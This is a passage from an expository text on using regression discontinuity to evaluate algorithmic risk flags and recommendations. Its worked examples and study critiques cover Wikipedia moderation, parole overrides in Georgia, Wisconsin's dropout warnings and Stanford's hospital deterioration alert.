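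An organisation would have to use the same flag with different cutoffs to separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the score at which it starts. Wikipedia moved its cutoffs over time and kept the same labels, but it often moved them because a new version of the model had changed what a given score meant. A cleaner test would keep the model fixed and randomly assign some language editions a lower cutoff for the same flag.

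Wikipedia's developers have since added a newer model that predicts whether an edit will need reversing. They planned to start with a single cutoff of 0.95 for every edition, partly because separate cutoffs would be hard to maintain (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*). If Wang and Zhu are right that small editions make most use of the lowest flag, a cutoff that high may suit large editions better than small ones.

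## Parole officers and schools that need not follow the score

Wikipedia's moderators could ignore a flag, and nobody recorded which edits they read because of a flag. When an organisation keeps such records, an analyst can estimate the effect of review itself, even if staff often did not follow the rule.

Suppose officers at the benefits agency choose which claims to review, and a score of 70 or more prompts a review but doesn't require one. Just below 70, they review 30% of claims, and 12% of decisions are wrong. Just above 70, they review 80% of claims, and 9% of decisions are wrong.

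The prompt therefore prevents 3 errors per 100 claims. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) calls this an intention-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of assigning a treatment, whether or not the case receives it. The agency needs this figure to decide whether to keep the prompt. But it understates how much a review helps, because officers would review some of these claims without the prompt and skip others despite it.

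### Dividing one jump by the other

Claims at the cutoff fall into four groups, depending on whether officers would review them on each side of it. *Distributional Discontinuity Design* (2026) sets out the usual names for these groups. Officers would review always-takers on both sides, never-takers on neither, compliers only above the cutoff, and defiers only below it.

If there are no defiers, the review rates give the size of each group. The 30% of claims that officers review below 70 must be always-takers, the 20% that they skip above 70 must be never-takers, and the remaining 50% must be compliers. Crossing the cutoff makes no difference to always-takers or never-takers, so all 3 prevented errors must be among the 50 compliers. Review therefore prevents 6 errors per 100 compliers. In general:

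effect for compliers = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the treatment rate

In the example, this is (9 − 12) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = −6 percentage points.

The division also magnifies random noise. If crossing the cutoff raised the review rate by only 5 percentage points, the analyst would multiply both the jump in errors and its margin of error by 20.

An analyst can sometimes improve precision by removing never-takers in advance. *Effect Identification and Unit Categorization in the Multi-Score Regression Discontinuity Design* (Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues, 2025) studies an LED manufacturer that applies several cutoff rules at once, and shows when an analyst can leave out items that a particular rule could never affect. The benefits agency could likewise leave out claims too small to qualify for review, but not every claim that officers skipped, because the skipped claims below the cutoff include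 the compliers.

### Defiers and warning banners

Cattaneo and Titiunik explain that the ratio equals the treatment effect for compliers only if there are no defiers and the cutoff affects the outcome solely through the treatment.

Defiers could exist at the agency if some officers assumed that colleagues would handle the prompted claims and spent their own time on claims just below 70. Suppose 55% of claims are compliers, 5% are defiers, 25% are always-takers and 15% are never-takers, so the review rates are still 30% and 80%. Suppose also that review prevents 6 errors per 100 compliers and 20 per 100 defiers. For every 100 claims, crossing the cutoff then prevents 3.3 errors among compliers and causes 1 among defiers, who lose their review. Dividing the net fall of 2.3 by 0.5, the difference in review rates, gives an estimated effect of 4.6 errors per 100, which is smaller than the effect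 in either group.

The other assumption fails at a compound cutoff. Suppose the software also puts a warning banner on every claim scoring 70 or more, and officers take more care over the claims they would have reviewed anyway. If the banner lowers the error rate for that 30% of claims by 1 percentage point, it accounts for 0.3 points of the overall 3-point fall. Dividing the remaining 2.7 points by 0.5 gives the true figure of 5.4 errors prevented per 100 compliers, rather than 6.

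The same banner would bias the estimate more in a study where few officers responded to the prompt. If the review rate rose by only 10 points at the cutoff, those 0.3 points would inflate the estimate by 3 errors per 100 compliers instead of 0.6.

### Why the jump puts no value on overrides

Compliers are the cases where staff do what the rule or recommendation suggests. This limits what RD can show about overrides.

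Imagine 100 defendants at a cutoff where the software's recommendation changes from "release" to "detain". Judges follow the recommendation for 60 of them. Whatever the software recommends, they would release another 25 and detain the remaining 15. Just below the cutoff, judges detain only those 15, overriding the recommendation to release them. Just above it, they detain 75 and release the other 25, overriding the recommendation to detain them.

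The jump in any outcome comes entirely from the 60 defendants whose treatment changes. However many of the 25 whom judges always release would abscond, the number is the same on both sides of the cutoff, so it cancels out when one side is subtracted from the other. The same is true of outcomes for the 15 whom judges always detain.

RD therefore measures the value of deferring to the recommendation. It can show whether detaining the 60 did more good than releasing them, but not whether judges were right to override the software in the other 40 cases. In Albright's bail study, the recommendation changed only five or six decisions per 100 at the cutoff, so the jump can't show whether the other decisions were wise.

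### Comparing compliers with everyone else

Bertanha and Imbens (2020), in *External Validity in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs*, propose a check that can recover some of this information. The analyst plots average outcomes against the score separately for treated and untreated cases, then tests each plot for a jump at the cutoff. A jump means compliers differ from the cases that staff treat the same way on both sides of the cutoff.

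Suppose that 21 of the 85 defendants whom judges release just below the cutoff miss court, as do 3 of the 25 released just above it. The 85 consist of 25 whom judges release on either side of the cutoff and 60 compliers, whom they release only below it. If the always-released defendants miss court equally often on both sides, they account for 3 of the 21 below the cutoff, and compliers account for the other 18. So 12% of always-released defendants miss court, compared with 30% of released compliers. Judges who overrode the recommendation to detain chose much safer people than those they detained on the software's advice.

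This is only a partial check on overrides. It shows that judges could pick out safer defendants, but not what detaining those defendants would have achieved. It also doesn't cover the 15 whom judges always detain, because nobody sees whether they would have come to court. And if judges impose stricter conditions when they release someone against advice, those conditions may explain part of the difference.

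Bertanha and Imbens designed the comparison mainly to test whether an effect for compliers might apply to other cases at the cutoff. The benefits agency's figures might be as follows.

| | Just below 70 | Just above 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims reviewed | 30% | 80% |
| Errors among reviewed claims | 10% | 10% |
| Errors among unreviewed claims | 12.9% | 5% |

The error rate among reviewed claims does not jump at the cutoff, so compliers and always-takers have similar error rates when officers review them. But the error rate among unreviewed claims falls sharply. Never-takers have an error rate of 5%, while the figures imply that the rate for compliers would be 16% without review. Officers seem to be skipping the easy claims. Reviewing those too could not prevent 6 errors per 100 claims, because only 5 per 100 have errors.

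Arai, Hsu and colleagues, in *Testing identifying assumptions in fuzzy regression discontinuity designs*, use outcomes and treatment together to test the fuzzy design. If its assumptions hold, officers would review every always-taker on both sides of the cutoff with the same result, and compliers can only add to the reviewed claims above it. The number of claims that are both reviewed and wrong therefore cannot fall at the cutoff, and in the table it rises from 3 to 8 per 100 claims. The number that are unreviewed and wrong cannot rise, and it falls from 9 to 1.

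The agency would pass this test, but that would not rule out an effect from the warning banner. The same table is consistent with a banner that lowers the always-takers' error rate from 10% to 9% and a review that prevents 5.4 errors per 100 compliers. The agency would have to ask its staff or check its software to find out what else happens at 70.

### Overrides by parole officers in Georgia

To measure the value of overrides, an analyst needs something that changes whether an override happens. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, set out to use the random assignment of parole officers in the US state of Georgia. Some officers override more often than others, so a parolee's chance of an override would depend partly on which officer they were assigned.

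Georgia's algorithm gave each parolee a risk score from 1 to 10. It recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. The level determined how often parolees reported to their officer and whether they did so in person or by phone. Officers could override the recommendation with a stricter level (a "harsh override" in the study) or a less strict one (a "lenient override").

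The study used 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9 were next to the two cutoffs. Officers followed the recommendation for 6,157 of them. The table shows the share of each group arrested for a new felony or misdemeanour within three years.

| Recommended level | Followed | Harsh override | Lenient override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (score 5) | 54.5% of 1,771 | 51.8% of 371 | – |
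| High (score 6 or 8) | 63.3% of 2,979 | 56.3% of 570 | 62.4% of 943 |
| Specialised (score 9) | 68.1% of 1,407 | – | 66.6% of 311 |

These counts add up to 941 harsh and 1,254 lenient overrides. The study's summary table swaps the two totals, which appears to be a mistake because the arrest rates beside them match the breakdown above.

Assamidanov and Powell estimated that harsh overrides reduced the chance of a new arrest by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on which characteristics they adjusted for. Lenient overrides had no statistically significant effect, with estimates ranging from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 1.5.

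The study has no instrument, despite the plan to use random assignment. Its main regression compares parolees who received an override with those who did not. It adjusts for their recorded characteristics but includes no variable for the officer. Random assignment would give each officer a similar group of parolees, but the officer still chooses which of them receive an override.

The study also uses the cutoffs only to select parolees with borderline scores, whereas RD would compare outcomes across the cutoffs. Assamidanov and Powell found no significant differences in recorded traits between parolees just above and just below the cutoffs, but they needed to compare the traits of parolees with and without overrides.

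Those two groups differed considerably. Parolees with harsh overrides were more often male and had served longer sentences. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers are stricter with people they consider more dangerous, so the true benefit is probably larger than their estimate.

The records suggest that the bias may be in the opposite direction. Parolees with harsh overrides had more past arrests for violence than those whose officers followed the recommendation, but fewer for drug offences (1.26 on average, compared with 1.89) and property offences (1.88, compared with 2.18). Officers may have worried about violence, but the study counted any new arrest, including for minor offences. When the researchers adjusted for criminal history, the estimated benefit fell from 8.0 points to 6.0, so part of the earlier estimate was probably due to which parolees the officers chose for harsh overrides.

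The recommended level also distorts the comparison, because harsh overrides cannot happen among parolees recommended for specialised supervision, who are the most likely to reoffend. Without adjustment for personal characteristics, the estimated benefit of harsh overrides is 7.4 points, close to the raw gap between all parolees with a harsh override and all those whose officer followed the recommendation. Comparing only parolees with the same recommended level reduces that gap to about 5.3 points. For lenient overrides, the same comparison turns a rise of about 1.5 points into a fall of 1.

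The lowest published estimate, 5.2 points, also adjusts for events during supervision. The override partly causes these events, so adjusting for them can remove some of its real effect or introduce a new bias.

### Using the officers as an instrument

Random assignment could have helped if the researchers had compared officers. Suppose strict officers make harsh overrides for 20% of parolees who score 5, and other officers do so for 5%. If the strict officers' parolees reoffend 0.9 percentage points less often, dividing by the 0.15 difference in override rates gives a 6-point reduction for compliers. Compliers are now the parolees who would get a harsh override from a strict officer but not from the other officers. Unlike the jump at a score cutoff, this would estimate the effect of overrides.

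Comparing strict and lenient officers would need the same two assumptions as the fuzzy design. First, strict officers must not differ in other ways that affect reoffending, such as being better at helping parolees find work. Second, any parolee who would get a harsh override from a lenient officer must also get one from a strict officer. This second assumption could fail if officers who are strict about violence are relaxed about drugs.

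### More supervision or better judgement

Even an unbiased estimate would not show that officers judge parolees better than the algorithm does, because a harsh override also brings closer supervision. If closer supervision reduced reoffending by 6 points for everyone, officers could choose parolees for it at random and get the same result.

Officers show good judgement if the people they choose for closer supervision benefit more from it than others would. According to the counts in the table, officers gave closer than standard supervision to 17% of parolees who scored 5 and to 79% of those who scored 6 or 8. A fuzzy RD at that cutoff could estimate the effect on compliers, who get closer supervision when the algorithm recommends it. If closer supervision reduced reoffending by 2 percentage points for compliers and by 6 for similar parolees with harsh overrides, officers would appear to be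 choosing people who benefit more. But with whole-number scores, separating the effect of supervision from the underlying rise in risk would be as hard as it was in Berg's mortgage study.

The result for lenient overrides is somewhat better evidence of judgement. If closer supervision reduces reoffending, relaxing it should increase reoffending unless officers choose people who don't need it. After adjustment for criminal history and parole conditions, the estimate was a fall of 1.0 point, with an implied 95% interval from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 1.3. But officers may have chosen parolees who were safer for reasons missing from the data, which could hide some harm from relaxing supervision.

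Closer supervision could also reduce new arrests without making anyone less inclined to commit crimes. An officer who sees a parolee often may notice more parole violations and send that person back to prison, where a new arrest is less likely.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* measured the accuracy of overrides and found that they did not improve predictions of reoffending. This does not necessarily conflict with the Georgia result. If an officer correctly identifies a dangerous parolee and closer supervision then prevents a crime, the override will look like a wrong prediction.

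### A dropout warning for schools

Georgia's records showed which supervision level each parolee received. Wisconsin's schools had even more freedom to ignore a score, and the data researchers analysed do not show how the schools responded.

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system used more than 40 facts about each student in grades 5 to 8, such as test scores, attendance and family income, to predict the chance of finishing high school on time. Schools received a list that marked each student green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first but did not require it, and a red label might lead to tutoring, counselling or no action.

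Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used RD to estimate whether the labels helped students graduate in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The software put a margin of error around each predicted chance, almost always about 0.03 either way. It labelled a student high risk if the whole range was below 0.785, low risk if the whole range was above it, and moderate risk otherwise. The label therefore changed from moderate to high at a prediction of about 0.755.

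The researchers had data on about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts. They used a bandwidth of 0.01 and included only districts that logged in to the system, which left 1,888 students around the cutoff between moderate and high risk. They found no sign of manipulation, and students on the two sides of the cutoff had similar attendance and family backgrounds.

They estimated that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points compared with a moderate-risk one (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimated rise was 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

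Perdomo and colleagues describe their conclusions as largely insensitive to the bandwidth. Every interval does include zero, but the estimate for a high-risk label fell to 2.4 points when they doubled the bandwidth and rose to 5.7 when they halved it.

A study with an interval this wide has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 10 points or more. A Wisconsin school at the 85th percentile for graduation is about 5 points above one at the 35th, and changing a label from yellow to red is very unlikely to have twice that effect.

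### Useless help or no help

The jump in graduation equals the share of students who receive help because of the red label, multiplied by the effect of that help. The same jump can therefore result from a large effect on a few students or a small effect on many.

| Extra students helped, per 100 | Effect of help on graduation | Jump in graduation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 0 | 20 points | 0 points |
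| 60 | 8 points | 4.8 points |
| 24 | 20 points | 4.8 points |

Wisconsin's interval includes all four. If schools are giving red-labelled students useless tutoring, the state should look for something better. If the tutoring works but schools don't offer it in response to the label, the state should give them more staff or clearer instructions. Perdomo and colleagues could not divide the jump in graduation by the jump in help because their data do not show which students received help.

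Restricting the analysis to districts that logged in does not guarantee that staff looked at these students' scores when it mattered. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, but one visit was enough to download every score, and the log-in records don't show whether anyone acted on the scores. The records also begin only in 2018. By then all four year groups had entered ninth grade, which is when counsellors mainly used the scores.

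The system could also have helped students without causing a jump in graduation rates at the state's cutoff. According to Perdomo and colleagues, schools typically rank students by score and start with those at greatest risk. A counsellor with time for 20 students would work down the list to the twentieth, whether that student's label was red or yellow. Help would then stop at a different score in each school.

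The researchers used another test to look for such effects. The state retrained its model every year, so similar students in different years could receive different predictions. If those predictions affected graduation, they should help forecast who graduated, even after accounting for all the student data the model used. Adding them made almost no difference to the forecasts. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the test assumes that the yearly changes in the model were random.

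Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could do just as well by directing help to struggling schools. Among the 11% of students with the lowest predicted chances, 61% graduated on time. When the researchers used only school and district data to make the predictions, the figure was 68%. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, so the researchers expected the same help to add about as many graduates in either. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that a system built on school or district data would be "much more actionable". But the RD estimate cannot show that help would work equally well in both groups, because it applies to students at the cutoff, who are the least at risk of those labelled red.

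Recording what people do after a recommendation makes a finding of no effect much easier to interpret. In *How Does Course Recommendation Impact Student Outcomes?*, Godfrey (2025) studied a large American university that recommended an extra writing course to new students who scored 16 or below on a questionnaire. Students could ignore the advice, but the university recorded which courses they took. Of those advised to take the extra course, 70.4% did so, compared with 3.7% of the rest. Godfrey found no significant effect on grades or pass rates in the standard writing course. These rates of enrolment cover all scores, and students close to the cutoff may have ignored the advice more often. But unlike Wisconsin's officials, the university could check enrolment near the cutoff before deciding whether to change the course or how it advised students.

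## Hospital alerts when the score keeps changing

Wisconsin's schools received one prediction per student each year, but hospital software may score a patient every 15 minutes. If a high score leads staff to treat the patient differently, the treatment can change later scores. The analyst then has to choose which score to use as the running variable, and a poor choice can make a helpful alert look useless or harmful.

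Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) faced this choice in a study at Stanford Hospital in California. Their paper, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, estimated that an alert reduced the chance of an emergency call, a cardiac arrest or a move to intensive care by about 10 percentage points for patients near the cutoff.

### An alert at a score of 65

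The software came from Epic Systems, which also supplied the hospital's electronic records. Every 15 minutes it combined 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the patient would get worse. When the score reached 65, the patient's nurse and physician received an alert to hold a joint review, called a huddle. They worked through a checklist and considered preventive steps, but did not have to take any particular action.

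*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) explains how the hospital chose 65 as the cutoff. The hospital tested the score on 6,232 stays, counting only emergencies that came 6 to 18 hours after a prediction, so that staff would have had time to act. At that cutoff, about one in five flagged patients had such an emergency, and the flags caught only about one in five emergencies. Because the score was only moderately accurate, the designers decided to tell staff that a patient was at high risk without showing them the number.

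Regression discontinuity works better when decision-makers can't see the score. In Kentucky, the label that judges heard changed at the cutoff even before the law recommended anything. At Stanford, by contrast, a nurse saw no warning for a patient scoring 40 or 64, so the alert was the only thing that changed at 65.

Gallo and colleagues studied 9,938 patients admitted to four general medical units between January 2021 and November 2022, after the alert had started in each unit. Only about 8% of them ever reached a score of 65.

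### The fall in escalations

The main outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a call to the rapid response team (critical-care staff who come to the bedside), a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac arrest. The running variable was each patient's highest score, which was within 7 points of the cutoff for 963 patients. The estimates at the cutoff were as follows.

| Outcome | Bandwidth | Effect in percentage points | 95% interval |
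|---|---|---|---|
| Any escalation (main estimate) | 7.00 | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Any escalation, bandwidth chosen by formula | 6.09 | −11.9 | −22.3 to −1.5 |
| Any escalation, curved lines | 10.22 | −14.3 | −26.0 to −2.6 |
| Any escalation or death | 8.17 | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 6.04 | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid-response call or cardiac arrest | 8.24 | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
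| Death in hospital | 9.72 | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

Gallo and colleagues rejected the formula's bandwidth of 6.09 because an outlier below the cutoff seemed to have influenced it. They used 7 instead, which made the estimated benefit slightly smaller. They also tried bandwidths from 1 to 15 points. Every estimate favoured the alert, but the intervals included zero once the bandwidth exceeded 9 points.

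The main interval comes close to zero. It may also be too narrow, because the study describes no correction for the bias from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship.

The estimate may also be too large. A study with an interval this wide has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 14 points or more. If the alert really reduced escalations by 5 points, an estimate would have to be almost twice that size to be statistically significant. The result for deaths is even less precise and is consistent with the alert preventing 6 deaths per 100 patients at the cutoff or causing nearly as many.

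The estimate covers the score, the alert and the huddle together, so it does not show that the hospital needed this particular software. An alert based on a score without AI might have worked as well. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays. A machine-learning model was the best at identifying patients who were getting worse, but NEWS, a score that does not use AI, came second.

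The checks on the Stanford comparison were reassuring. Patients on the two sides of the cutoff were similar in age and in other illnesses. For a placebo test, Gallo and colleagues used patients whose scores were calculated but not shown to staff, either before the alert started or in units that did not have it. Among 1,731 such patients near the cutoff, escalations were 2.7 percentage points more common just above 65, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1. This is some evidence that, without the alert, escalations do not become less common just above 65.

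None of these checks would show whether the alert drew attention away from other patients. A nurse who holds a huddle about a patient scoring 66 has less time for one scoring 64, and may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the second patient is safe. Either effect would raise escalations just below the cutoff and exaggerate the alert's benefit. Wikipedia's flags may similarly have moved moderators' attention from one edit to another.

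### Escalations that staff decide

A rapid-response call is a decision by staff as well as a sign that a patient is getting worse. An alert could lead a nurse to call the team for a patient who would have recovered anyway. It could also bring a physician to the bedside who handles the problem without calling the team, so calls would fall even if the patient became just as ill. Staff also decide on transfers to intensive care, the single outcome with the largest estimated fall. Cardiac arrests depend less on such decisions, but Gallo and colleagues did not report them separately from calls.

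Another possibility is that deaths without a rapid-response call, an intensive-care transfer or a recorded arrest were more common just above the cutoff. Adding deaths to the main outcome reduced the estimated benefit from 10.4 points to 7.0, and this change affects only patients who died without any of those three events. If the two estimates had used the same bandwidth, the difference would mean that such deaths were 3.4 points more common just above the cutoff.

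Chance or the difference in bandwidth could explain this. But the huddle checklist in the 2021 protocol included a review of the patient's resuscitation status, and staff in some huddles may have decided to keep a dying patient comfortable on the ward. Such decisions would reduce escalations without preventing any deterioration, and might be what the patient wanted. A hospital could check by asking doctors who do not know the scores to read a sample of records from both sides of the cutoff and judge how ill each patient became.

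Staff were supposed to document each huddle. In a supplement, Gallo and colleagues charted how often staff did so, but they did not use these records in their estimate, which is the effect of sending the alert, however staff responded. Dividing that estimate by the jump in documented huddles, as in a fuzzy design, would not give the effect of a huddle, because a nurse may respond to the alert by only checking on the patient, and a team may hold a huddle without recording it.

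Holdsworth and colleagues had planned to measure much more of the response, including which staff took part, what they did and how long they took. Such records could help researchers tell whether the huddle had any effect beyond that of the alert alone.

### How an alert can change the highest score

Gallo and colleagues needed one score per patient, so they used the highest score recorded before any escalation or death. This shows whether the patient ever reached 65 and should therefore have triggered an alert. But the highest score for a patient above 65 may reflect how ill they became after staff had responded to an alert, whereas for a patient below 65 it reflects how ill they became without one.

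Suppose that without alerts, 100 patients would have a highest score just below 65 and another 100 just above it, and that 20% of each group would need an escalation. The hospital then introduces an alert that lowers the risk of everyone who triggers it by 4 percentage points. Treatment also stops some patients' scores from rising, including those of 25 sicker patients who would have reached 75 but now peak just above 65. Without the alert, 40% of these 25 would have needed an escalation, and with it 36% do.

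The group just above the cutoff now contains 125 patients. Sixteen of the original 100 need an escalation, as do 9 of the 25 newcomers. That makes 25 out of 125, or 20%, the same rate as just below the cutoff. The alert helped everyone who triggered it, but RD would show no effect.

Gallo and colleagues recognised this problem and defended their analysis with three arguments. Patients near the cutoff reached their highest score with little or no delay after their first score of 65 or more. There was no sign of extra patients just above 65. And if the alert did lower patients' highest scores, the researchers expected their estimate to understate its benefit.

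The lack of delay is weaker evidence than it appears. If treatment lowers a patient's score right after the alert, the first score above 65 is also the highest, so the delay is zero. The 25 newcomers in the example could all show no delay. A long delay would suggest that scores had kept rising after the alert.

The argument about hidden benefit is reasonable if alerts only lower scores, but they can also raise them. Worried staff may measure patients more often and catch a brief peak they would otherwise have missed. Some patients then move from just above 65 to a much higher score. If those patients are sicker than those who stay just above 65, the alert will look more effective than it is.

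Stopping the record at the first escalation can also mislead. Suppose 20 of 100 patients just above 65 would move to intensive care as soon as they reached that score. The alert leads to treatment that delays four of these transfers by a day but prevents none. By the time those four patients move, their scores have reached 75, so the group just above 65 now has 16 transfers among 96 patients. That is a rate of 16.7%, compared with 20% just below, and the alert appears to have reduced transfers by 3.3 percentage points.

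The opposite can happen if staff respond to the alert by calling the rapid response team at once. For some patients, the record then stops at a score near 65, when it would otherwise have climbed to 75 before a call. These patients add escalations to the group just above the cutoff, which makes the alert look worse.

Goulden, who had led an RD study of contrast scans and kidney function, wrote a letter about the Stanford study to the same journal in 2024, and Gallo and two colleagues replied. According to *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, the exchange was about the choice of bandwidth and when patients first crossed the cutoff relative to their highest score. The bandwidth matters because the result is no longer statistically significant at bandwidths above 9 points. But a narrower bandwidth does not solve the timing problem, because the alert may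 have changed which patients are in even the narrowest band above 65.

### A model with two assessments

*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Subir Hait, Michigan State University) works out what RD estimates when an alert changes later scores. In the model, staff assess each patient twice. X is the first score, and Z is the second score the patient would have without an earlier alert. If X reaches the cutoff, an alert goes out and the second score becomes Z − K. The alert lowers the second score if K is positive and raises it if K is negative. A patient whose score reaches the cutoff at either assessment gets treated, and treatment has the same effect whenever it begins.

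The analyst uses the higher of the two recorded scores as the running variable. Hait shows that the jump at the cutoff then has two parts:

jump = true effect + (u₊ − u₋)

Here u₊ is the average risk that patients just above the cutoff would have had without treatment, and u₋ is the same average for patients just below. In an ordinary RD, u₊ and u₋ are equal under the continuity assumption. They can differ here because the alert changes which patients' scores peak just above the cutoff.

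If the alert can only lower later scores, it can add patients to the group just above the cutoff but cannot remove any. The size of the error is then:

error = share of patients just above who are extra × (untreated risk of the extra patients − u₋)

In the earlier example, 25 of the 125 patients were extra, and their untreated risk was 40% rather than 20%. The error was therefore 0.2 × 20 = 4 percentage points, which cancelled the true reduction of 4. With no extra patients, there is no error. The same reasoning applies if the alert can only raise later scores, except that patients are then missing from the group just above the cutoff.

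A density test is therefore useful when feedback runs in only one direction. The test can miss a real jump, so Hait recommends bounding the error by multiplying the largest jump consistent with the data by the largest plausible difference in risk.

### When patients move in both directions

If the alert lowers some patients' scores and raises others', the number of patients just above the cutoff may stay the same while the mix of patients changes. Hait gives an example in which the alert reduces risk by 4 percentage points but the RD estimate is an increase of 1 point.

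In the example, the two scores are unrelated, and each is spread evenly from −1 to 1, with the cutoff at 0. A patient's untreated risk is 40% plus 20 percentage points times Z, so it ranges from 20% for a patient whose second score would be −1 to 60% for one whose second score would be 1. After an alert at the first assessment, the second score falls by 1 for half of patients and rises by 1 for the other half.

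Suppose 200 patients have a first score just above the cutoff. Without feedback, 100 of them would have a lower second score, so their scores would peak just above the cutoff. The average untreated risk of these 100 would be 30%. The other 100 would have a higher second score, so their scores would peak further above the cutoff.

Feedback changes which patients peak just above the cutoff. Of the 100 who would have peaked there, 50 now have a higher second score and leave the group. Another 50 patients, who would have gone on to higher scores, now have a lower second score and join it. The patients who left had an average untreated risk of 30%, and those who joined have an average of 50%. The group still contains 100 patients, but its average untreated risk has risen from 30% to 40%.

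Other patients reach their highest score at the second assessment, and feedback does not affect them because they had no earlier alert.

| | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score at first assessment | 100 patients, 30% untreated risk | 100 patients, 40% untreated risk |
| Highest score at second assessment | 100 patients, 40% untreated risk | 100 patients, 40% untreated risk |
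| Average untreated risk | 35% | 40% |
| Observed risk | 35% | 36% |

Treatment lowers the risk just above the cutoff from 40% to 36%, but the risk just below it is 35%, so the alert appears to do harm. A density test doesn't detect the problem because there are 200 patients on each side.

Hait tested common remedies in simulations. Halving the bandwidth made the estimates noisier but did not remove the error. Using machine learning to adjust for patients' other characteristics made the estimates more precise, but they were still wrong. More data made the usual 95% intervals less likely to contain the true effect. The share that did fell from 81.5% with 20,000 patients to 32.5% with 200,000.

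An analyst who suspects feedback in both directions can still calculate a range for the true effect, but has to assume how many patients moved. In the example, 50 patients joined the group of 200 just above the cutoff and 50 left it. Even if the analyst knew that no more patients than this had moved, and that untreated risks lay between 20% and 60%, the true effect could be anywhere from a 9-point reduction to an 11-point increase.

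The example is extreme, because a shift of 1 is half the length of the scale, equivalent to an alert moving a patient's next score by 50 points on Stanford's scale. In this version of the model, the error grows with the square of the shift, so halving the shift to 0.5 cuts the error from 5 points to 1.25, and RD would show a reduction of 2.75 points instead of 4. A shift of 0.2, equivalent to 10 points at Stanford, would produce an error of 0.2 points. The error would be larger if later scores predicted escalations more strongly than in the example.

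Hait does not reanalyse the Stanford data, judge whether the hospital's estimate is right, or show that feedback in both directions occurs in any real hospital. The model also leaves out patients whose records stop at an escalation.

When software reads a patient's electronic record, an alert could plausibly lower or raise the patient's later scores. Successful treatment should lower them. But staff also order more tests after an alert, and Hait cites a 2018 study which found that the presence and timing of laboratory tests predicted survival, independently of the results. A model that had learned this pattern might raise a patient's score simply because worried staff had ordered more tests.

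### Starting from the first score

Because an alert cannot change a score recorded before it, an analyst who has every score can use each patient's first score as the running variable and compare patients just above the cutoff with those just below it.

Some patients whose first score is just below the cutoff will cross it later, so the analyst needs a fuzzy design. In Hait's example, everyone whose first score is just above the cutoff gets treated, as do half of those just below it. Treatment lowers risk by 4 points, so the average reduction is 4 points in the upper group and 2 in the lower one. Dividing the 2-point difference by the difference in treatment rates, 0.5, gives the true effect of 4 points.

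This works only if an early alert has the same effect as a late one. Suppose an alert at the first assessment lowers risk by 6 points, but one at the second lowers it by 4. The average reduction would be 6 points in the upper group and 2 in the lower one. Dividing the 4-point difference by 0.5 would give 8 points, which is more than either alert achieves. Early alerts seem likely to help more, since alerts are meant to give staff time to act.

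The first-score method is also less precise. In simulated samples of 20,000 patients, its estimates were right on average but varied almost twice as much as those based on the highest score. The loss of precision would probably be greater at Stanford, where fewer than one patient in twelve ever reached a score of 65, so very few are likely to have had a first score close to it.

Hait suggests reporting both analyses where possible. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the alert may have changed later scores, though a difference between early and late alerts could also cause this. Feedback may still be present when the results agree, because its effect on the estimate can be small.

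When staff measure the same thing repeatedly, it can matter which measurement an analyst uses as the score. Schaffer and Tomlinson's *From cutoff to causality* discusses an RD study of alerts in Wales that warn of sudden kidney damage when the level of creatinine in a patient's blood rises by a set amount. Doctors may measure creatinine several times during a hospital stay. An analyst who used the highest value would have to consider whether treatment after an alert had kept creatinine from rising further.

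### When the hospital updates the model or the cutoff

Stanford used the same cutoff throughout the study. Other hospitals may raise a cutoff because too many patients cross it, or retrain the software on recent cases. One patient's treatment can then affect another's score. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, extend RD to these changes.

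Their main example is a clinic that scores each patient's risk of heart disease and refers those above a cutoff to a prevention programme. Suppose the programme prevents a heart attack in one of the first patients. When the clinic retrains the software, that patient's good outcome lowers the scores of similar people, so a later patient falls below the cutoff and isn't referred. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects what happens to someone else.

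An ordinary RD would treat all patients with a score of 12% as alike, even though those scored before the update could be very different from those scored after it. A patient who scored 12% before the update might have scored 18% after it, while another who scored 12% after the update might have scored 9% before.

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues therefore calculate what they call counterfactual risks, the scores a patient would have received under each version of the software and cutoff that the clinic used. With two versions, each patient has two scores. The analyst compares patients whose full sets of scores are similar, rather than those who got the same score at the time.

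Suppose the clinic raises its cutoff from 10% to 15% without changing the software. A patient with a 12% risk would get a referral before the change but not after it, so the analyst can compare early and late patients at that score. Under a fixed cutoff, every patient scoring 12% would get the same treatment.

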